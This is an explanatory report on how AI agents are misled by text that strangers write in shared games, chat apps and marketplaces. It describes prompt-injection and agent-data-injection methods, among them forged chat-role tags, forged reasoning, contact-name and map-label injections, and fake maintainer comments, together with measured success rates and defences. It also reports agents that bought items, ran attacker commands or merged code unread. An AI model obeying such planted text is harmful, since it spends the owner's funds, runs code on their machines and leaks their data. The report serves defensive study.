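# Agents that read text written by other users in shared persistent worlds

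## Who writes the text, who reads it, and whose access is used

In multiplayer games, shared workspaces, social networks and online marketplaces, users leave text for other users to find later. A player puts up a sign, a colleague comments on a document, or a seller writes a listing. AI agents now also read this text for people who ask them to compare prices or sort bug reports, and an agent may mistake a stranger's sentence for an instruction or an established fact. The agent acts with its owner's accounts, files and money, so the damage depends on which of these it can use.

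An agent here is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a text, running in a loop with tools. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is a function the model can call, such as a web search or a purchase. The model writes a call, the surrounding software runs it, and the result comes back as more text for the model to work from.

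The owner is the person or organisation that the agent serves and whose access it uses. An outside author is anyone else who can write into the shared world, meaning the game, workspace, network or marketplace where the text stays. The agent reads what outside authors wrote and acts as the owner. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) distinguishes the agent acting as the owner, the legitimate author of a page, and an attacker, all three present on one screen. An agent cannot ignore all outside authors to avoid the hostile ones, because it needs to read what honest ones write, such as a seller's description in a marketplace.

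### Instructions and data in one stream

A model's context is everything that goes into it at one step. Anthropic says this includes system instructions, tools, external data and message history, and notes that tools pull in new context as the agent works. The developer wrote some of the context and the owner typed a request, but after an hour of browsing, people neither of them knows may have written most of the rest.

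The software joins all this into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and the model computes a likely next token from the whole sequence. A database also receives commands from a programmer and data from strangers, and for years attackers hid commands in the data, a technique known as SQL injection. Parameterised queries solved this by sending the stranger's input to the database separately, so that the database engine can never interpret it as a command. Language models have no equivalent, as David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

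Developers usually use special tags to mark each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). The tags also set priority, so system instructions take precedence over the user's messages, and the model should treat tool output, which includes anything fetched from a shared world, as information, not as commands.

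To test how far models respect the tags, Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity while it processed identical web text wrapped in different tags. Because only the tags varied, the classifiers could learn only the trace that a tag leaves. The researchers then wrapped an entire conversation about gardening in user tags and ran it through an open model, gpt-oss-20b. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as its own reasoning, with an average probability of 85%, against 2% for user text. An outside author can choose that style even though the provider controls the tags. The same measure also predicted how often agents could be made to leak data. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

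Not every model is easily fooled. In his running notes, Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes a public challenge in which people tried to extract a secret from an email-reading agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (Willison, 2026). Some 6,000 attempts failed. Willison credits the labs' training with making such attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying a system in which one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

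### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model, usually to get past the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the agent's owner places instructions in content that the agent will read. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) adds that this content enters the model's input during normal operation, so the attacker doesn't need to break into anything. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, without ever accessing the recruiter's system.

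People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into producing something its maker forbids. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, objects to this confusion because developers who think injection only embarrasses the model's vendor conclude that it is not their problem.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues published the first systematic account of attacks through text that a model reads, *Not what you've signed up for*, in February 2023. They observed that everyone had until then assumed the attacker would be the person writing the prompt. They listed places where an attacker could put instructions, including websites and social media posts retrieved by a search, emails processed by a mail assistant, and code comments read by a programming assistant. They sorted the possible harms into information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated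 content and loss of availability, categories they adapted from ordinary computer security.

Greshake and colleagues also tested the attacks on mock applications built with OpenAI's models and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions hidden in a page steered the chat, usually for the rest of the session. Bing Chat's filter blocked some requests when a user typed them but not when they were in a page. For safety, the researchers used local pages they controlled and planted nothing in public. Their experiments therefore showed that a model would follow instructions in text it had only been asked to read, but not how well the attacks would work for an outside author on someone else's platform. The models they tested are long obsolete, but their division of the problem is still standard.

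### An item name on its way to a purchase

In an imaginary game with a player-run market, players can rename their belongings. One player renames an iron sword "Cheapest Sword in Town" and lists it for 40 coins. The game server stores a record containing an item number, a type, the seller's account, the price and the name. The server enforces the price by charging a buyer exactly 40 coins, but it doesn't check whether the name is true, though it may limit the name's length and block swear words.

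The next day a second player, who has never met the seller, tells an agent to buy a cheap sword. The agent calls the tool that lists the market, and the server returns its records. The agent's software then turns the records into plain text, a step called serialisation. This step can easily erase the difference between a field the server guarantees and one a stranger filled in. The text is added to the context alongside the player's request.

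The model now has to choose its next step based on a text that lists "Cheapest Sword in Town" at 40 coins and, a few lines down, another sword at 12. It buys the second sword if it compares the prices, but if it treats the name as a fact, it pays 40, and the owner spends 28 coins more than necessary. The game's log records the purchase under the owner's account, with no sign that a stranger's joke played a part.

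The seller may have meant no harm and may not have known that agents shop there. If the seller had phrased the name as an instruction, it would have reached the same context through the same field and listing.

Something close to this happened to Cline, a coding assistant. Its developers had set up an agent to sort incoming issues (bug reports and requests) on their public GitHub page. The agent's prompt included the title of each issue, which any GitHub user can write. According to Willison, the researcher Adnan Khan found that a title could get the agent to run commands on its machine, and that this opened a way to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. The developers did not deal with the report promptly. An anonymous attacker then published an altered release, now retracted, which installed an extra program on users' machines but did nothing more dangerous.

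### The confused deputy

Computer security researchers call this pattern the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for debugging output. The customer did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills.

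Hardy rejected the obvious fixes. The compiler could not refuse all files in other directories, because customers had good reasons to name them, and it could not rely on a list of sensitive files, because someone would have to keep updating it forever. The problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and the operators, with "no way to keep them apart". Hardy recommended using capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

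An agent in a shared world fits the description of a confused deputy because it holds the owner's authority, and an outside author who lacks that authority gets the agent to exercise it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) notes that, unlike in the Tymshare case, the attacker now reaches the deputy through "the very natural-language content the agent was asked to read". Hardy's customer had to run the compiler, while the sword's seller ran nothing and had no dealings with the agent before the purchase.

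Capabilities help less here than they did with the compiler. They can usefully limit an agent to the market and a budget of 50 coins, but the permission to buy a sword is the same whether the agent chose that sword because of its owner's wishes or a misleading name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two graphs. The delegation graph records who passed authority to whom, and the provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. A service such as an inbox or a market appears in both, because the agent has permission to use it and it is a source of untrusted text. According to the paper, a sound decision at the moment of a tool call needs both graphs, and a valid credential covers only the delegation graph. Information-flow control tries to address provenance by enforcing rules about what data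 from a given origin may influence.

David C is more pessimistic. He argues that programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but that language models are "inherently confusable" and designers should concentrate on limiting what a confused model can do.

### Why a shared world differs from a hostile web page

In much of the early work, the attacker owns a website. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for injection detectors, distinguishes this attacker from one who only uses someone else's site, such as a seller who uploads a product listing or a forum member who posts a comment. A site's owner controls everything on the page, including text that human visitors cannot see, but has difficulty getting an agent to visit.

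An attacker who can comment on a page that agents often retrieve needs no special access and no knowledge of what any particular owner will ask, and one comment may reach the agents of many owners. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. Across 176 questions in 11 topics, pages that users can write to, on sites such as Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube, made up 17–23% of everything that three open systems retrieved. The systems also retrieved some of these pages repeatedly, and one fetched the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

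The text also remains available long after it is written. Zhang and colleagues describe how a Google search summary drew on an 11-year-old Reddit joke to recommend putting glue in pizza sauce. The joke's writer is very unlikely to have had AI summaries in mind.

An agent, or a filter in front of it, can refuse to open a site with a bad reputation, but that does not protect against a malicious comment on a reputable site. The test tasks in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* illustrate this with GitLab, a platform for software projects. The agent's own user administers a trusted repository, and the attacker uses an external account to add an issue or comment to it. An agent could refuse all user-written pages, but when Zhang and colleagues dropped them from the search results, the attack failed and the reports got worse.

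Someone with an ordinary Reddit account can add a comment but cannot rewrite what others posted, and moderators may delete the comment. After publicity about an early version of the study, a forum on medical supplements recognised that it was a target and changed its moderation.

### The lethal trifecta and what it leaves out

The best-known rule of thumb for judging an agent's exposure is the "lethal trifecta" that Willison described in June 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instructions to find private data and send it to the stranger. Willison advises people who combine tools from different suppliers to avoid giving an agent all three capabilities.

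A shared world can supply two of the ingredients at once. Its posts are untrusted content, and its comment box lets an agent send data to an attacker who can read the same thread. Willison's example is a connector that lets agents use GitHub. With this one tool, an agent could read public issues, which an attacker might have filed, open the owner's private repositories, and expose their contents in pull requests (proposed code changes).

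The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). It doesn't cover an agent that deletes files or spends money on a stranger's instructions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the last ingredient to include changing state, such as through purchases, deletions and posts. Under this rule, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of the following in a single session: untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally.

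Willison welcomed the rule, but in an addition to the same post he objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe. He pointed out that this combination can do harm even without access to private data. The agent in the sword market, for example, reads strangers' text and can buy. Unless the owner's funds count as a sensitive system, the agent can overpay and still comply with the rule.

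An agent can also do harm by passing on something false. Meta treats misinformation in an agent's answer as a less serious outcome, which the rule does not address. Zhang and colleagues altered search results on their way to the agent, without changing the live web. In one test, a single sentence added to the snippet of a Reddit post led a research agent to recommend a restaurant that did not exist. In the wider experiment, adding as few as 13 words put the attacker's chosen name in 38–51% of the reports for which the search engine returned the altered snippet. The agents had no private data and bought nothing. The added text looked like an ordinary diner's recommendation, and lightweight anomaly detection did not reliably identify it.

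## How names, profiles and labels are mistaken for orders or trusted records

A chat platform stores each message as a record with separate fields, such as an account number, a display name, a subject and a body. A program can read the account number alone, whatever the author wrote in the body. A language model cannot query a record in this way, so the agent's software converts the record to text. In that text, only labels and punctuation show where an outside author's words begin and end.

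### From a record to a line of text

OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot, is a personal AI assistant that people run on their own devices and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. When someone shares a location with it, the app supplies a latitude and a longitude, and sometimes a place name, an address and a caption. The coordinates are numbers, but the place name, address and caption are free text and can contain whole sentences.

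Clawdbot's *Channel location parsing*, an early version of the project's documentation, says that the software kept the values from such a record in separate fields for its own code and also added them to the incoming message as a readable line. For the Eiffel Tower, the model received a pin symbol, the name, the address and the coordinates in brackets, with the caption "Meet here" on the next line. The symbol and coordinates suggested that the first line came from a map, but nothing distinguished the caption from a sentence the owner had typed.

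Many tools use stricter formats. JSON, a common one, puts each field's name in quotation marks and each record in curly braces. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels at which such punctuation separates things in an agent's context. It separates one field from the next (such as an email's sender from its body), one email from another, and one tool call and its result from the following call.

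When an ordinary program reads JSON, a parser finds the boundaries between fields by fixed rules. A user's text may contain quotation marks, so the software that writes the JSON escapes them by adding a character that marks them as part of the text. The parser then never mistakes them for the end of a field. A model, however, infers the structure from how the text looks, and Choi and colleagues found that it often treats escaped punctuation as a real boundary.

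### Why short fields get little attention

Developers have learned to be wary of sentences in the body of an email. People expect a name field to contain a name, but often nothing enforces this. The vCard format, a standard way to exchange contact details between phones and mail programs, has no check on what its free-text fields contain.

Tests have also concentrated on longer text. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, simulates an office worker's email, chat, banking and travel bookings and plants attacks in what the agent reads. According to *SPILLWAY* (2026), the attacker in AgentDojo controls free text, such as email bodies and web pages, but only one short name, that of an external chat channel. A developer can therefore learn little from a low attack success rate on AgentDojo about whether an agent resists attacks placed in contact names or map labels.

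The owner may also see less of a short field than the model receives. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, call an injection hidden when the agent receives content that the user's view leaves out. By this definition, the same text can be hidden in one app and visible in another. For example, a contact list that shows only 20 characters hides the rest of a long name, even if the limit was meant only to keep the screen tidy. Chang and colleagues point out that human review works only if the reviewer's screen shows what the agent received, and that even then the reviewer may not understand it. They also found that most of the nine benchmarks they examined focus on visible attacks in plain language.

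### Contacts and map labels sent to OpenClaw

The security company Imperva tested these fields on OpenClaw in 2026. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes a scenario in which a stranger sends the owner a contact and a reason to forward it to their assistant, such as looking up the contact's business. The owner forwards it, and the stranger's text reaches the assistant in a message from the owner's own account.

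OpenClaw already wrapped web pages in markers labelling them as external and untrusted, but not contacts or locations. It wrote a contact into the message as a name and a number between two punctuation marks. Names can also contain both marks, so they did not reliably show the model where the name ended. Contacts can also include fields such as an address and an employer, but the name was the only free-text field that OpenClaw always passed on. The Hacker News reported that the owner saw only the start of a long name because WhatsApp and the receiving app both shortened it.

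Imperva tested a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was the latest Gemini model at the time. It planted text instructing the agent to download and run a program from a server that Imperva controlled. The program was harmless and only created an empty file to prove that it had run. The attack worked through the name of a contact, the full-name field of a vCard and the label of a shared location. The agent did not follow the instruction when Imperva hid it in an image, in a colour close to the background.

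Imperva's explanation is that developers train models against attacks through images because people have often reported them, whereas attacks through contacts are unusual. This fits the argument of Ye and colleagues that models resist injections mostly by recognising familiar patterns, not by working out where text came from. But the contact's name reached the model as text inside the owner's message, while the image reached it as an image, which could also explain the result. Imperva showed that an outside author could run code on an owner's machine through a name field, but it tested only one model and gave no success rates.

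OpenClaw's developers changed the software in version 2026.4.23, before Imperva published. According to the release notes, OpenClaw now puts the free text of contacts, vCards and locations in a separate block of JSON labelled as untrusted, instead of in the message body. The newer documentation, *Channel location parsing*, again uses the Eiffel Tower as an example. The message body now contains only the coordinates, and the name, address and caption appear in a block headed "Location (untrusted metadata)".

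The block restores information about authorship that the old format discarded, but it only helps if the model follows the heading. Style can outweigh such labels. When Ye and colleagues put text written in a user's style inside the tags for tool output, four open models still registered it as user text, with an average probability of 76–88%. Imperva describes OpenClaw's change as hardening and found similar formatting in other assistants. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting tools to models, but no standard covers how to pass contacts and locations from messaging apps to a model, so each developer decides how to do it.

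### A channel description in the system prompt

OpenClaw had an earlier flaw of this kind in its connection to Slack, a workplace chat platform. Each Slack channel has a topic and a description, usually a line or two about its purpose. NIST's *CVE-2026-24764 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that OpenClaw could copy this text into the system prompt, which holds the developer's highest-priority instructions. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.2.2, and version 2026.2.3 fixed it.

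In this case the software had already given an outside author's words the highest rank, so the model could have followed them without misreading anything. Applying the ranking perfectly would have made it more likely to do so.

The official record, CVE Program's *OpenClaw has Remote Code Execution via System Prompt Injection* (2026), rates the flaw's severity at 3.7 out of 10, which is low. The score is based on a complex attack that requires an account with some privileges and a user's participation, and that does limited harm to the confidentiality and integrity of data. The record also includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which lists no known exploitation.

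The title's "remote code execution" sounds much more serious than the score of 3.7. The advisory behind the record, GitHub's *GHSA-782P-5FR5-7FJ8* (2026), explains part of the gap. The flaw matters only to owners who have connected Slack, and if they have also let the agent use tools, an injection could trigger unintended tool calls or expose data. The risk is small if the agent can only chat, but much higher than the score suggests if it can run commands.

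The February fix covered topics and descriptions but not every name that a group chat supplies. In April, OpenClaw also removed group names and participants' labels from the system prompts for group chats, in the same release that changed how it handled contacts. A chat app has many small text fields, and developers who fix them one at a time can easily miss some.

Ordinary code can also rely too much on a name. The Hacker News reported five flaws in OpenClaw's extensions for Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams. The owner could list the people allowed to instruct the agent, but the software matched the list against display names, which users can change, rather than permanent account numbers. Someone who took an allowed person's name could get onto the list. GitHub's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) rates the Slack version as high severity and gives 2026.5.3 as the first stable release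 with a fix. Even a perfectly serialised record would not have helped, because the author could write the field that appeared to identify them.

### Text that poses as a higher-ranking speaker

A model sometimes mistakes an outside author's text for someone else's, even when the software correctly supplies it as tool output. The tags that mark who is speaking are also text, so an outside author can imitate them.

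Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, measured how much such imitation helps an attacker. They wrapped standard planted instructions in a copy of the target model's own tags, so that part of a tool result resembled a new message from the system or the user. Across six models with public tags, plain instructions succeeded in an average of 5.18% of attempts on AgentDojo, and wrapped ones in 32.05%. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks that steal data or do direct harm, the wrapping roughly tripled the average success rate, from 15.13% to 45.90%.

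The researchers also forged whole conversations, in which a fake user and a fake assistant discussed the attacker's request until it seemed reasonable. With imitation tags, these conversations succeeded in an average of 52.33% of InjecAgent attempts.

The increase varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, the rate rose from 0% to 57.3% for GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2's rate changed little because the model uses only a light separator between speakers. If so, clear tags meant to keep speakers apart make a model easier to deceive once an outside author copies them.

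An attacker doesn't need to know the exact tags. When the researchers tried one open model's tags on three commercial models whose tags are secret (GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), the average success rate on InjecAgent rose from 4.4% to 29.6%. Filtering out known tags did not solve the problem either, because a simple filter matches only exact strings, while a model also responds to similar ones. The attacks still did better than plain ones after the researchers randomly altered a tenth of the characters in the tags.

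Ye and colleagues found that tags are not necessary. They placed the same harmful request in web pages with 212 different framings, some of which stated that the text came from the user. These made up 24% of the framings, but all of the top 5% when the researchers ranked them by how strongly the model registered the request as the user's. Imitating the model's own reasoning also worked. In an agent test, ordinary injections succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on all but one model, and adding forged reasoning raised the rate to 56–70% on every model. In a separate test on harmful chat requests, rewording the forged reasoning in a neutral style while keeping its argument reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that the attack worked because of the style rather than the argument.

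*ChatInject* tested models from 2024 and 2025, so its success rates are weak evidence about current models. A forged conversation of several turns fits in a web page or a long comment, but not in an item name that a game limits to 30 characters.

### Text that poses as a trusted record

An outside author can also mislead an agent without giving it any order. Suppose an owner tells an agent to follow only requests from the owner's manager. The agent uses the sender field, which the email service fills in, to tell who sent each message. If the agent mistakes text in the body of a stranger's email for a second email from the manager, it will do what the stranger wants while following its owner's instruction.

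Choi and colleagues named this agent data injection in July 2026. They divide the data in an agent's context into trusted data, which the tool or the agent generates itself, and untrusted data, which outsiders can influence. An email's sender field is trusted in this sense, as are the identifier of a button on a page and the record of which tools the agent has called. The body of an email is untrusted. They define the attack by comparing outputs. Let M be the model, I its instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the text that the attacker adds to U. The sign ≈ means "gives almost the same output as":

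- Instruction injection: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)
- Agent data injection: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

In both instruction injection and agent data injection, the attacker can write only to the untrusted data. The model treats the attacker's text as part of its instructions in the first case and as trusted data from a tool in the second.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on commercial agents, starting with three that browse the web: Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. Each agent's software gives the model a numbered list of the buttons and text on a page. The model picks a number, and the software clicks the matching button. On a test shop, the researchers posted a product review that resembled an entry in this list. A user asked only for a summary of the reviews, but the agent tried to open more of them and clicked the buy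 button instead. Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation first, but its message did not identify the button. The attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives buttons random identifiers that an attacker cannot predict.

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which help programmers write and run code, failed in two other situations. In one, a user asked the agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended in a GitHub discussion. The agents generally refused commands from ordinary commenters. But when a stranger's comment resembled a record of a second comment, by a maintainer, they thought the maintainer had written the command in it and ran it on the user's computer. In the other, the user asked for a review of a proposed code change whose description resembled an earlier tool call with a harmless result. The agent concluded that it had already inspected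 the code, so it merged the change without reading it.

By default, all three coding agents ask the user before they run a command. This gave little protection because the deceived model wrote the explanation shown with the request. In the Claude Code example, that explanation wrongly attributed the suggestion to the maintainer. To catch the error, a user would have had to open the GitHub page.

Sometimes the only result was that the agent misidentified who wrote a message. ChatGPT and Claude named the wrong sender when connected to email, and Claude Code attributed an ordinary member's post to the channel's administrator when connected to Slack. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports, but Nanobrowser's developers had not responded when the paper appeared.

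To isolate the weakness, Choi and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 157 short tests without an agent, with questions such as who had written the first comment or how many events a calendar contained. The models returned the attacker's data in 31.3–43.3% of tests with JSON and in 33.3–100% of those with lists of page elements. Incorrect punctuation did not stop the attack, which succeeded in 35.8–43.3% of tests with GPT-5.2 and JSON whichever characters the researchers used to imitate the boundaries. Completeness mattered more, since stray fields that did not form a whole record succeeded in only 11.8–20.0% of tests. The models seem to have responded to whether a passage looked like a record overall, whereas a parser would have checked each character.

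Removing every suspicious character from untrusted fields cut the rate for JSON to 3.0% or less. But web addresses and file names contain the same characters, and the models' accuracy on harmless questions dropped from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%.

### Why separating instructions from data is not enough

The researchers then tested a complete agent, running on GPT-5.2, in AgentDojo, using the benchmark's 935 existing instruction injections and 108 data injections of their own. Without extra defences, the instruction injections succeeded in 0.2% of attempts and the data injections in 49.1%. Across the defences they tested, instruction injections never succeeded in more than 0.7% of attempts, while the success rate for data injections varied widely.

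| Defence | What it does | Success rate of data injection |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Searches incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Compares the agent's actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the steps before reading outside text | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable code to the name of each field | 28.7% |
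| CaMeL without policies | Keeps outside text away from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls and their details by policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | Also tracks the origin of data and limits its use | 0% |

The comparison probably exaggerates how much more dangerous data injection inherently is. AgentDojo's attacks have been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train models against them, whereas the data injections were new. Models may get better at resisting data injections too, and Choi and colleagues suggest extending training to cover them. Their attacker also has to know the format in which the agent presents data. The researchers could observe many formats on their own computers or read them in open-source code, but some exist only on the provider's servers. To learn those, they had to trick the model into revealing them, which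 does not always work.

However, training cannot explain the whole gap, because several of the defences are designed to detect something that data injections lack. Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections but none of the 108 data injections, which contain no orders for it to detect. AlignmentCheck approved 94 of the 108, because an agent that applies "the maintainer's fix" is doing what its user asked. It referred the other 14 to a human, but only one of them for the right reason.

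A plan made in advance fails in a similar way. It can stop an agent from adding a payment that nobody asked for, but it can't verify the account number for a payment the user did request. CaMeL without policies uses one model to choose actions and a second, which cannot call tools, to extract facts from outside text. A planted order never reaches the first model. But if the second model extracts the wrong sender or account number, the first acts on it as an ordinary value.

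Random field names counter the forgery because an outside author cannot reproduce a code that changes each time. They protected tasks in which the agent had to look up a particular field, but not tasks such as adding up a list of transactions, where the agent counted a forged entry along with the genuine ones even though its code was wrong. With the defence, the agent still completed 83.3% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without it.

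Only CaMeL's strict mode stopped every data injection, by recording where each piece of data came from and restricting what that data could influence. It also cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks to 36.5%. A less strict version let 23.1% of the attacks through, because a bug dropped the record of where a value came from when the second model extracted it.

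## Multiplayer games and virtual worlds

Players in multiplayer games frequently write to strangers, many of whom are opponents. The rules often allow bluffing, so a game's operator may see nothing to fix when one player's message misleads another player's agent.

### Where players leave text and how agents receive it

Most multiplayer games have chat, and many let players name characters, groups, ships or items. In Minecraft, players can also put up signs, which stay in place until someone breaks them. SpaceMolt, an online space game whose players are AI agents, has four kinds of chat, according to its *Game Features*: for everyone at one location, for everyone in a star system, for members of a faction, and for a single recipient. It also has a forum, and players choose short status messages, four-character clan tags, and names for themselves, their factions and their bases. They also write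 notes, which include maps, secret coordinates and trade guides, according to SpaceMolt's *Eighteen Days in the Cosmos* (2026).

An agent connected through a programming interface receives all this as text, often together with data from the game itself. *PillagerBench* (2025), a benchmark in which teams of agents compete in Minecraft, puts the chat log into an agent's prompt along with its health, hunger, position and inventory. Another of the benchmark's prompts includes chat messages only from the opposing team, so a rival can add text to the prompt by chatting.

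Since February 2026, SpaceMolt (2026) has included the other party's username in the result of a trade. An agent that buys ore therefore receives a name that another player made up, inside a message that the server generated. Developers tend to neglect short fields like this one.

An agent that sees the game as images, like a human player, has to read text from pixels. Chat and menus are easy to read because they stay in a fixed place on the screen. A sign in the landscape is harder to read because its appearance changes with distance, angle and light.

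RS-SDK, a kit for agents that play a RuneScape-style role-playing game, hides chat by default to prevent scams and prompt injection, though owners can turn it on. The project also aims to support research into how agents cooperate and compete, and hiding chat limits that research because agents can't use it to bargain.

### Mindcraft and its code-writing setting

Mindcraft, created by Kolby Nottingham and Max Robinson, connects language models to Minecraft so that a bot can talk, gather materials and build. Its documentation opens with a warning not to connect the bot to public servers with coding enabled. The coding setting, which is off by default, lets the model write programs and run them on the owner's computer.

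With the setting off, the model controls its character through commands that the project supplies. A player who misleads the bot through chat might get it to give away its diamonds or wreck a house, but the damage stays in the Minecraft world. With the setting on, the model writes new code, and the possible damage depends on what that code can access. Mindcraft runs the code in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the rest of the computer. The developers warn that the bot is still vulnerable to injection on public servers and strongly recommend adding another layer, such as a Docker container, to separate it from other files and processes on the machine.

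If those barriers failed, a stranger's chat message could lead to code running with the owner's access. That access is valuable even on a computer used only for games, because the setup instructions in an earlier version of the documentation, *Crafting minds for Minecraft with Language Models and Mineflayer!*, have owners put their keys for paid model services in a file. That version also told owners to enable coding only on local or private servers, where they have some control over who else can write text the agent reads.

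Glama's *Minecraft MCP Bot* describes a project with fewer safeguards. The bot gives the model every command in Mineflayer, a library for controlling Minecraft characters, with no filtering or sandbox. Its developers call the current risk high and say the bot is unsafe for public servers. Neither project's warning cites an actual attack.

Agents in Minecraft can give considerable weight to each other's text. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which 50 agents, all running on GPT-6.1 Sol, had three hours to build a thriving civilisation. They sent about 5,900 messages and shared files on a common machine. Ada, the agent listed first in the directory, became the leader, largely because of that position. The others asked it for approval, and it wrote the colony's plans, including an order after the third night to stop optional digging and wait in lit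 shelters. All 50 agents worked for the same experimenters, so there was no outside author and no attack.

### SpaceMolt

SpaceMolt went live on 31 January 2026. Its developers reported that by 18 February, 1,663 players had registered, they had sent 38,398 chat messages and started 336 forum threads, and 31 player-written notes were in circulation. *Dispatches from the Void*, an index of the developers' posts, lists 4,700 players for the second month, with 1,400 online at once.

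The February report also mentions 28 critical fixes in one release. An audit on the fourth day had found faults in login, rate limits, transactions, input checks and combat rules. These were ordinary software flaws and are not evidence that players were injecting instructions into each other's agents.

The clearest warning about injection in SpaceMolt comes from ClawHub, a registry of skills (packages of instructions that an agent loads to gain an ability). An automated review in ClawHub's *SpaceMolt* (2026) passed the skill for playing the game but noted that other players' messages could influence the agent or cause it to post publicly under its owner's identity. ClawHub advises treating forum and chat content as untrusted and requiring the owner's approval before the agent follows another player's instructions. This advice is hard to follow in a game built on trade and alliances, where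 many honest messages are requests. SpaceMolt allows an action every ten seconds, and an owner who had to approve every response to another player would have little reason to use an agent.

The developers also post on the forum, and an agent has good reason to treat their announcements differently from a player's. In February 2026 they extended the label on their own threads to every view of the forum, including the data that agents receive. An agent can use the label to tell the developers from the players, unless it is fooled by an imitation, as the models that Choi and colleagues tested often were.

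Players' text also reaches a bot that SpaceMolt's developers use to read bug reports on Discord, a chat service, and propose changes to the game's code. A player's bug report could affect the server that everyone uses, much as an issue title could affect the release of Cline. The developers say the scariest question about the bot is what stops a player from exploiting it. They don't let it merge its own changes, so a human makes the final decision. But that person has limited means of judging a change, because the server has around 480,000 lines of code and nobody on the team has read any of it.

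### Text on objects in 3D scenes

Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, studied models that read text from camera images. An attacker leaves an object with writing on it, such as a whiteboard or a poster, in view of a robot's or headset's camera. The model's task is to describe its surroundings, and the writing contains an instruction to describe them falsely, for example by calling an office a library.

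The researchers used three scenes in the Unity game engine: an office, a home and a suburban neighbourhood. A camera moved through each scene along straight lines, as a robot might, and along a freer path that a person had recorded. Each route produced 400 images. To place the object, one model proposed four positions and scored them on whether the attack worked and whether the object looked natural there, using results from earlier positions to save time. A different model then described the images. An attack succeeded if the description adopted the false claim, but not if it merely reported a sign with those words on it.

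Averaged over the three scenes, the attack succeeded in 57.5–66.5% of images, depending on the models and the route. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the describing model, the success rate was 28.8–32.5% with a position chosen in one try, and searching for a position roughly doubled it.

Li and Chen repeated the test in a real office, home and neighbourhood, with a person placing the object according to a model's written directions. The success rate was 55.8% with GPT-4o-mini and 52.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. These figures come from 216 images, but many were blurred, darkened or otherwise altered copies, so there were far fewer separate views.

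In the virtual scenes, telling the model to ignore any instructions in the image cut the attack success rate from 63.1–65.1% to 43.4–48.6%. The lowest rate, 39.3–41.6%, came from first asking a model whether anything looked physically wrong, such as floating text, and then warning the model describing the image about it. A detector that was supposed to output a code word whenever an image contained instructions missed every attack and raised a false alarm on 13.9% of clean images.

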